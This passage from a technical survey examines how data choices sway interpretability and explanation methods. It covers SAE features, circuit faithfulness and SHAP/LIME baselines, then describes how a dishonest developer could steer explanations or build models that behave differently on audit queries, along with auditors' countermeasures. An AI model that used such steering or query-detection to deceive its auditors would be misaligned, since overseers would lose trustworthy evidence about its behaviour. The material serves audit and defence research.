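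The choice of training text mattered more than the choice between the base model and the chat model. An SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset and model, so they could not measure how much of the difference came from the random seed. A gap of one feature against more than 32 is probably too large for the seed alone to explain.

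Other experiments suggest a trade-off between general and specialized training text. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested SAEs for GPT-2 small on words with several meanings. SAEs trained on general text had higher recall, and those trained on text from the test's domain had higher precision. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that these features transferred inconsistently to other kinds of questions.

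Changing the text used to evaluate a trained SAE can have much less effect. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one set of features for several language models and measures how much the models share them. These measures stayed essentially the same on Wikipedia text that the SAE had not seen in training. The result concerns the SAE as a whole and does not show whether training on Wikipedia would have produced the same features.

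### Circuits and their faithfulness scores

A circuit is a small part of a model that researchers identify as responsible for a task. To find one, they treat the model as a network of components joined by connections, score each connection by its effect on the task, and keep those with the highest scores. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes this method for the task of choosing a singular or plural verb. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", the second of which is called the corrupted prompt. They subtract the probability of plural verbs from that of singular verbs, and measure how much this difference changes when the first prompt replaces the corrupted one.

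To test a circuit, the researcher freezes every connection outside it at the value it has for the corrupted prompt. The faithfulness score is

faithfulness = change produced by the circuit / change produced by the full model

Suppose the probability difference is −0.6 for the corrupted prompt, and rises to 0.8 in the full model and 0.5 in the circuit. Faithfulness is the circuit's rise divided by the full model's, which is 1.1/1.4, or about 0.79, where 1 is ideal.

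The same circuit can score differently on different prompts. If another pair of prompts changes the full model's output by only 0.02 and the circuit's by 0.10, the faithfulness is 5. That looks very poor, but the circuit's error is only 0.08, compared with 0.3 in the first example. Wu and colleagues conclude that extremely poor scores on individual prompts often come from a small denominator, here 0.02, rather than from a bad circuit.

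The circuit itself can also depend on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for each task, written in several sentence templates, and found a circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for choosing a verb fell into two groups that came from different templates and shared almost no connections. Circuits also grouped by template on the two other tasks they tested, and in a second small model. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways.

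Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found a milder effect of wording in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. The index averaged 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts, 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.56 when they resampled the original dataset. Two circuits of equal size share 89% of their connections at an index of 0.80, and 72% at 0.56.

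The two results are less contradictory than they seem. Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before selecting connections, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also did not paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found the two separate groups. The low figure for resampling is harder to interpret, because a newly generated dataset also contains sampling noise and so should change the circuit at least as much as resampling does, unless the experiments differed in some other way.

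Part of the noise comes from the approximations that researchers use to score connections quickly. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average, while the approximate scores often varied by more than their average. With 1,000 prompts, a variation equal to the average gives a standard error of about 3% of that average. Connections close to the cutoff can therefore enter or leave the circuit by chance, much as features with similar attributions changed places when Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that swapping examples for equivalent ones, or adding or removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit.

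The values used to replace the rest of the model have the same role as a baseline in the Shapley value. A researcher can freeze the other connections at their values for a corrupted prompt, or at their averages over many prompts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in this procedure. They concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on how the researcher removes the rest of the model.

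Méloux and colleagues' results for the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B show that this choice can change the circuit as well as its score. The model had to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt.

| Replacement value | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the first circuit | Share of prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 28 | 28 | 19% |
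| Average activation at each position in the text | 33 | 14 | 41% |
| Activation for the corrupted prompt | 16 | 16 | 20% |

The shared connections in the third column are calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices. The third circuit lies entirely inside the first, so the two do not conflict, even though their Jaccard index is only 0.57. The second circuit differs from the first, which lacks more than half of the second's connections. The same changes had much less effect on the verb task.

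Simplified versions of a whole model have a similar weakness. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that a simplified model can closely match the original on the data used to build it but behave differently on other data. A faithfulness score computed on the original prompts can't reveal this failure.

### Deliberate steering

None of these studies shows anyone deliberately choosing texts to give a component a false description and hiding that choice from an auditor. The closest examples are honest attempts to get better features. Kissane and colleagues chose chat data because they wanted features for refusals. They also cite a claim by Bricken and colleagues that adding text about biological weapons to the training data gave an SAE more features on that subject. These examples suggest that a developer can influence which subjects get features,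 and that a dishonest developer could leave a subject out.

Neuron descriptions may be especially easy to steer because they depend on only a few texts. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora data, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. Deleting that 1% would replace almost half of the evidence behind the descriptions, but the KL divergence between the old and new text distributions would be only −log(0.99), or about 0.01. In the earlier Gaussian example, moving one average attribution by half a standard deviation took a KL divergence of 0.125. However, the replacement sentences might suggest the same meaning, and Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test how often a description changes when its top sentences are removed.

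The company could alter a circuit by changing the mix of prompt templates. Suppose a connection scores 0.4 with one template and zero with another, and the cutoff for including it in the circuit is 0.1. With equal numbers of each template, its average score is 0.2, so it is included. If the first template makes up less than a quarter of the prompts, the average falls below the cutoff and the connection is excluded. The new mix needs a KL divergence of only about 0.13 from the equal mix, and an auditor would have to know the usual mix of templates to notice the change.

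Steering which features an SAE learns would take more work, because the company has to train a new SAE for each attempt and can't fully predict the features it will get. It could instead train several SAEs on the same unmanipulated data with different seeds and publish the one that lacks an embarrassing feature. Gerasimov and colleagues' results suggest that this would mostly leave out features that have little effect on the model's predictions, since features with larger effects tend to reappear with every seed.

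## How auditors can restrict or measure the dependence

A company that picks a background sample because it lowers the attribution to gender is choosing after seeing the results, as is a developer that trains several SAEs and publishes the most flattering one. An auditor can prevent the company from making this choice by drawing the background sample herself. She can also make explanation queries harder to recognize, ask for a surrogate that works under many distributions, or report how much an attribution could change.

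### Drawing and reporting the sample

The company first finalizes its model and its full list of records. It gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor writes down the explanation method, its settings and the comparison groups before announcing a random seed that determines which rows enter the sample. If privacy rules keep the data on the company's computers, the company can draw the sample there, because the seed prevents it from choosing the rows.

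The company could then steer an attribution only by luck, and the earlier Gaussian example showed that an honest random sample almost never moves one far. The Fool SHAP attack got past tests of the outputs because the company chose the men in the sample, which it could not do here. Small errors remain, but they shrink with the square root of the sample size, so they are typically ten times smaller with 10,000 rows than with 100.

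Hashing the list of records and sampling from it at random protects an audit only if the list is complete. A company could delete awkward cases before it computes the hash, so the auditor needs an independent count, for example from the decision letters the company sent. Random sampling also doesn't determine whether an explanation should compare an applicant with all applicants or only with accepted ones. Nor does it guard against a model that behaves differently on inputs unlike the real data.

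Readers of an explanation need to know how the analyst produced it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. Four of the items bear directly on the reference distribution:

- the baseline or reference distribution, and the number of samples drawn from it
- the value function, such as marginal or conditional sampling, or the distribution of perturbations
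- the approximation error, random seeds and variance
- the known failures that could affect this use of the method

The other items include the model output being explained, the grouping of features and the results of stability tests. Sarpong and Commey describe the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

One example is a report on a credit-risk model with 14 features. The report states that the background is 1,000 rows from the training data, that the software used marginal sampling, and that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Its claim that there is no sampling error, because the algorithm for trees is exact, holds only for those 1,000 rows. If the analyst drew them from a larger training set, another draw would give slightly different attributions.

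The item on reference data also doesn't cover who drew the sample or whether that person had already seen the explanations. A company could fill in all ten items truthfully even if it had selected the sample to hide discrimination. In an audit, the report should therefore include who chose the rows, when, by what rule, and how many other samples they tried.

### Queries that look like real data

A model can fool LIME and SHAP by behaving one way on real data and another on the artificial inputs these methods create, which are easy to recognize. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) replace those inputs with records from a data generator, a model that learns the distribution of the training set and produces similar records. In their tests against the attack by Slack and colleagues, this made both LIME and SHAP more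 robust.

The auditor needs trustworthy data to train the generator, and the generator must reproduce the relationships between features. If it still produces records of 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 30 years, the company can train a new classifier to recognize them. Like conditional sampling and gradient projection, the generator also makes it harder to tell which of two related features the model uses.

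Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, try to detect an attack in which a model switches to harmless behaviour on artificial inputs. They compare the model's output for each explanation query with its outputs for similar real inputs, because a model that switches gives many outputs that look unusual in this comparison. They report that this detected the attack on real datasets for both LIME and SHAP, and that a companion algorithm reduced its effect on the explanations.

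The method assumes that an unmanipulated model behaves similarly on artificial inputs and on real ones nearby. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the method could wrongly flag an unmanipulated model. It might also miss a subtler manipulation. For example, the off-data prices that the car insurer invented all fell within the range its real customers paid, so none of them would look unusual on its own.

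### Surrogates fitted for the worst case

An ordinary surrogate imitates the model on one distribution. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example in which two features are always equal in the data, the model uses only the second, and the surrogate uses only the first. The surrogate matches the model's predictions perfectly on this data, but may not match them on data where the two features differ.

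Their method, ROPE, chooses the surrogate g with the smallest error under the worst distribution in a set:

minimize over g the maximum over δ in Δ of E[loss(g(X + δ), f(X + δ))]

Here δ shifts every input by the same amount, and Δ limits both the largest change to any feature and the total change across features. Because this maximum is hard to compute, ROPE uses the worst shift for each input separately, which can only overstate the error. If the resulting average error is at most ε, then when one feature changes by a permitted amount, the changes in the surrogate's and the model's outputs differ by at most 2ε on average. The surrogate in the example above would fail this test.

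Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on bail decisions from two US states, school records from two districts and health records from two counties. They built each explanation with data from one place and measured its fidelity on data from both places. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation agrees with the model. The table shows some results for a neural network trained on the bail data.

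| Explanation | Fidelity, original state | Fidelity, other state |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Across the three datasets, fidelity fell by 0% to 7% for ROPE and by 12% to 23% for LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called MUSE. A small fall does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful. The fidelity of the single logistic regression barely changed between states, but it agreed with the model less often than LIME did in both states.

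These were natural differences between places, and nobody was trying to mislead the auditor. ROPE's guarantee covers shifts of the whole population, but a dishonest company would more likely reweight it. ROPE also runs the model on shifted inputs that may fall outside the data distribution, and a model built to behave differently on such inputs could return misleading outputs.

The same principle extends to reweighting. For f(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, the choice of inputs can give a least-squares line any slope between −2 and 2. If the surrogate must instead minimize its largest squared error over the whole interval, the only solution is a flat line at a height of ½, and reweighting the inputs cannot change it. On uniformly distributed inputs, this line has a mean squared error of 0.117, compared with 0.089 for the least-squares line. The company can still change the line by changing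 the permitted inputs. On the interval from 0 to 1, for example, the line that minimizes the largest error has a slope of 1.

### Reporting a range

An auditor can report the range of values that an average attribution could take under distributions close to the honest one, instead of trying to prevent steering. Let φ(r) be the pointwise attribution for input r, with mean μ and standard deviation σ under the honest distribution Q. The upper end of the range is the highest average of φ(r) under any distribution P with KL(P‖Q) ≤ ρ.

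The tilted distribution described earlier, here called P_λ, gives each input a weight proportional to Q(r) exp(λφ(r)). Because a KL divergence is never negative,

0 ≤ KL(P‖P_λ) = KL(P‖Q) − λE_P[φ] + log Z(λ)

where Z(λ) = E_Q[exp(λφ)]. For any positive λ, rearranging gives

E_P[φ] ≤ [ρ + log Z(λ)] / λ

The auditor can pick the λ that makes the right side smallest. For small λ, log Z(λ) is approximately λμ + ½λ²σ², so the right side is approximately μ + ρ/λ + ½λσ². This is smallest at λ = √(2ρ)/σ, and tilting Q by that amount reaches the limit. The same steps with a negative λ give the lower end, so the range is approximately

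μ − σ√(2ρ) to μ + σ√(2ρ)

The average attribution can move by √(2ρ) standard deviations in either direction, which is 0.2 standard deviations when ρ is 0.02. This formula is exact for Gaussian attributions. If the model outputs a probability, every pointwise attribution lies between −1 and 1, so the average can't move by more than √(2ρ).

In the hiring example with the uniform background, the attribution to being male has a μ of 0.375 and a σ of about 0.415. Deleting a share of the rows also produces a KL divergence, and the third column of the table uses this to give a sense of scale.

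| ρ | Movement in standard deviations | Share of rows whose deletion gives this ρ | Approximate range | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 0.334 to 0.416 | 0.334 to 0.417 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 2% | 0.292 to 0.458 | 0.294 to 0.459 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 9.5% | 0.190 to 0.560 | 0.199 to 0.565 |

The approximation fails for large shifts. To bring the attribution to zero, the company must remove all the women, which takes a KL divergence of 0.69, but the formula gives 0.41.

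An auditor can check a ranking by applying the formula to the difference between two attributions, since that difference is also an average. Under the uniform background, being male and lifting well have equal attributions, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.71. With ρ at 0.02, either attribution can exceed the other by 0.14, so the auditor should not rank either attribute above the other.

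Ranges calculated separately for each attribution overstate how far a company can move several attributions at once. If ten attributions are independent and ρ is 0.02, a company that moves them all equally, measured in standard deviations, can move each by only 0.06 standard deviations.

If the company supplied a biased sample as Q, the formula gives a range with the wrong centre. The formula also covers only reweighting of the inputs in Q. If the company altered records, P would include inputs that Q does not, and the KL divergence would be infinite. Like the convex hull result, the formula doesn't apply to conditional attributions or surrogate coefficients.

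### Choosing ρ

There is no standard value of ρ, but one way to choose it is to measure how much the population varies. If students rise from 10% of a bank's applicants to 15%, and nothing changes within either group, the KL divergence is 0.012. If they rise to 20%, it is 0.044. An auditor with several years of applications could set ρ at the largest divergence between consecutive years. Estimating the divergence across many features at once is difficult, so she would probably have to sort applicants into a few broad groups.

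She could also choose ρ from the sample size. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that an honest sample of n rows has an average above the top of the range is at most exp(−nρ). Setting this bound to 5% gives a ρ of 0.03 for 100 rows and 0.003 for 1,000. A reported attribution outside the range is then hard to explain by chance. This rule tests the company's sample but doesn't measure how the explanation would change as the population changes.

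As a third option, the auditor can report the smallest ρ at which her conclusion would reverse, much as Gupta and Rothenhäusler do for statistical findings. She then doesn't have to choose ρ in advance, and readers can decide whether a shift of that size is plausible.

A small ρ does not cover a deliberate change of comparison group. For example, if a bank accepts 60% of its applicants, limiting the background data to accepted applicants produces a KL divergence of 0.51 from the full applicant pool. The auditor should report that comparison separately because it answers a different question.

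### How many cases an outside audit needs

People outside the company may have only the decisions made about them and the explanations they were given. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines whether a group of them, such as rejected applicants who pool their letters, could detect false explanations.

In this framework, a local explanation for a person consists of a region around that person and a simple rule meant to imitate the model there. The explanation's local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor picks a threshold γ and estimates what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ. To do this, the auditor needs to see several people in the same region, so the size of the regions matters most. Let λ now stand for the share of the population in the smallest region.

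Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any auditing method, some model and some set of explanations will defeat it at least a third of the time if the number of cases n is too small. With the constants from their proof, n is too small when

n ≤ 1 / (2592 × ε × λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the tolerated error, both in the estimate and as a fraction of γ. The proof constructs two groups of models. In one, about half the explanations are bad, and in the other slightly more are. Unless many of the observed people fall in the same region, their decisions are equally likely under both.

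Regions can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear rule on a ball around her either has a local loss of at least 1/6, or the ball covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. The table uses λ = 3^(1 − d), ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.02.

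| Features | People in the smallest region | Number of cases that is still too small |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 340 |
| 20 | 1 in 1.2 billion | 8.4 million |
| 30 | 1 in 69 trillion | 207 billion |

The table shows only the scale of the problem. The lower bound uses rules that give a constant answer in a box, while the spheres concern linear rules in a ball, and real explanations may cover much larger regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an auditing method that needs data in proportion to 1/λ, so auditing is feasible when regions are large. They think rule-based explanations of tabular data with few features can meet this condition.

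An auditor who can run the model can estimate the local loss in a region to within 5 percentage points from about 400 inputs there, however many features there are. But if almost no real people fall in that region, most of those inputs must be artificial, and a model could behave differently on them than on real people.

The theorem doesn't cover Shapley values, because they provide neither a region nor a rule to check. An explanation can also pass the audit because its rule closely matches the model, yet still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users without access to the model can't verify explanations in typical high-dimensional cases, and that only an auditor with more access could.

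### Scoring an explanation by what it predicts

An auditor who has the company's data and predictions can test whether the features named in an explanation predict the model's output. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called AXE. For each person, AXE keeps only the features that her explanation ranks highest, finds the people most similar to her on those features, and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for her. The score is the share of people for whom this prediction is right.

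Suppose a model uses only the sign of x₁, and the data form four equal clusters, one for each combination of positive and negative x₁ and x₂. AXE gives a score of about 1 to an explanation that ranks x₁ as most important, because data points with similar x₁ get the same output. An explanation that ranks x₂ as most important scores about 0.5, because half the data points with similar x₂ get the opposite output. AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, so the model's behaviour away from the data can't affect the score.

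Rawal and colleagues used the German Credit, COMPAS, and Communities and Crime datasets to recreate the attack by Slack and colleagues. Each of the ten resulting models based its decisions on race or gender and had one or two harmless features as decoys. They compared AXE with two older scores, which measure how much the output changes when the features labeled important (PGI) or unimportant (PGU) in an explanation are perturbed. A score passed if it was higher for explanations naming race or gender than for explanations naming a decoy.

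AXE passed for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. For the German Credit model built to fool LIME, AXE gave gender 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while PGI gave gender 0.03 and the decoy 0.15. PGI and PGU fail because they also rely on perturbed inputs. PGI passed only weakly for the COMPAS models built to fool LIME, rating race above the decoys but well below the remaining features.

The test favoured AXE in two ways. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature, instead of using the output of a manipulated explainer. Race or gender also determined nearly every real decision, so that feature was bound to predict the decisions well. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a shorter paper about models that make similar predictions in different ways, reports the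 same scores and so adds no independent test.

AXE measures how well the features named in an explanation predict the model's output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it. If the data include each applicant's title (Mr or Ms), an explanation that names the title scores as well as one that names gender. The score also depends on its own reference distribution. If a model uses only gender, and the company supplies records in which every man has a forklift licence and no woman does, an explanation that names the licence gets a perfect score. AXE is therefore a useful check on a manipulated model, but only if the auditor draws the data.

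### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues doubt that checks like these can make post-hoc explanations adequate when the people giving and receiving them have opposed interests. They argue that only a true explanation helps a customer who has been refused credit, but that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. In the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every individual under a common type of model. A bank could pick the one that is hardest to contest and would not need to falsify anything.

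They also question whether explanations build trust. People come to trust an expert whose statements they can check repeatedly. A customer who receives one explanation can't do that, and the bank has little to lose by misleading her.

If a regulator fixes the explanation method, its settings and the reference data before anyone sees a result, a bank can no longer choose among explanations. The bank still controls the model, including how it behaves on inputs outside the data distribution, so the auditor also needs to test the model itself. Fixing the method makes explanations comparable between banks and from year to year, though it doesn't make them the only correct ones.

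Bordt and colleagues also argue that an examiner with enough access to test explanations properly would usually do better to test the decisions directly. For example, to find out whether a lender uses gender, she can change the gender in a sample of real applications and count how many decisions change. This test requires no attribution and no choice of background distribution, although some of the altered applications may be unrealistic.

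This objection seems right when the auditor already knows what she is looking for. Explanations are more useful for deciding what to test. An auditor who faces hundreds of features can use attributions from several fixed backgrounds to pick out a few suspicious ones, then test those directly. Finding nothing is weak evidence of innocence, since attributions can cancel. The original argument still holds for a customer who receives one explanation from the bank that refused her. Where society is unwilling to give the bank any such discretion, Bordt and colleagues recommend forbidding black-box models and using inherently interpretable ones.

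### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Bordt and colleagues wrote about a draft of the EU's AI Act that, in their reading, created no general duty to explain decisions. Article 86 of the final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, provides a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an organization bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

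She can then obtain from the organization "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national law may restrict this right, which applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the refused loan applicant could use Article 86. It also covers systems that price life and health insurance, but not car insurance.

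Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act, so the delay may not extend to Article 86. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank might argue that applicants can't rely on it before the later dates.

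Article 86 does not specify an explanation method or reference data. A bank could compare an applicant with everyone who applied or only with those it accepted, and describe either result clearly. The applicant could reasonably ask which group the bank used, but the article does not expressly require the bank to tell her.
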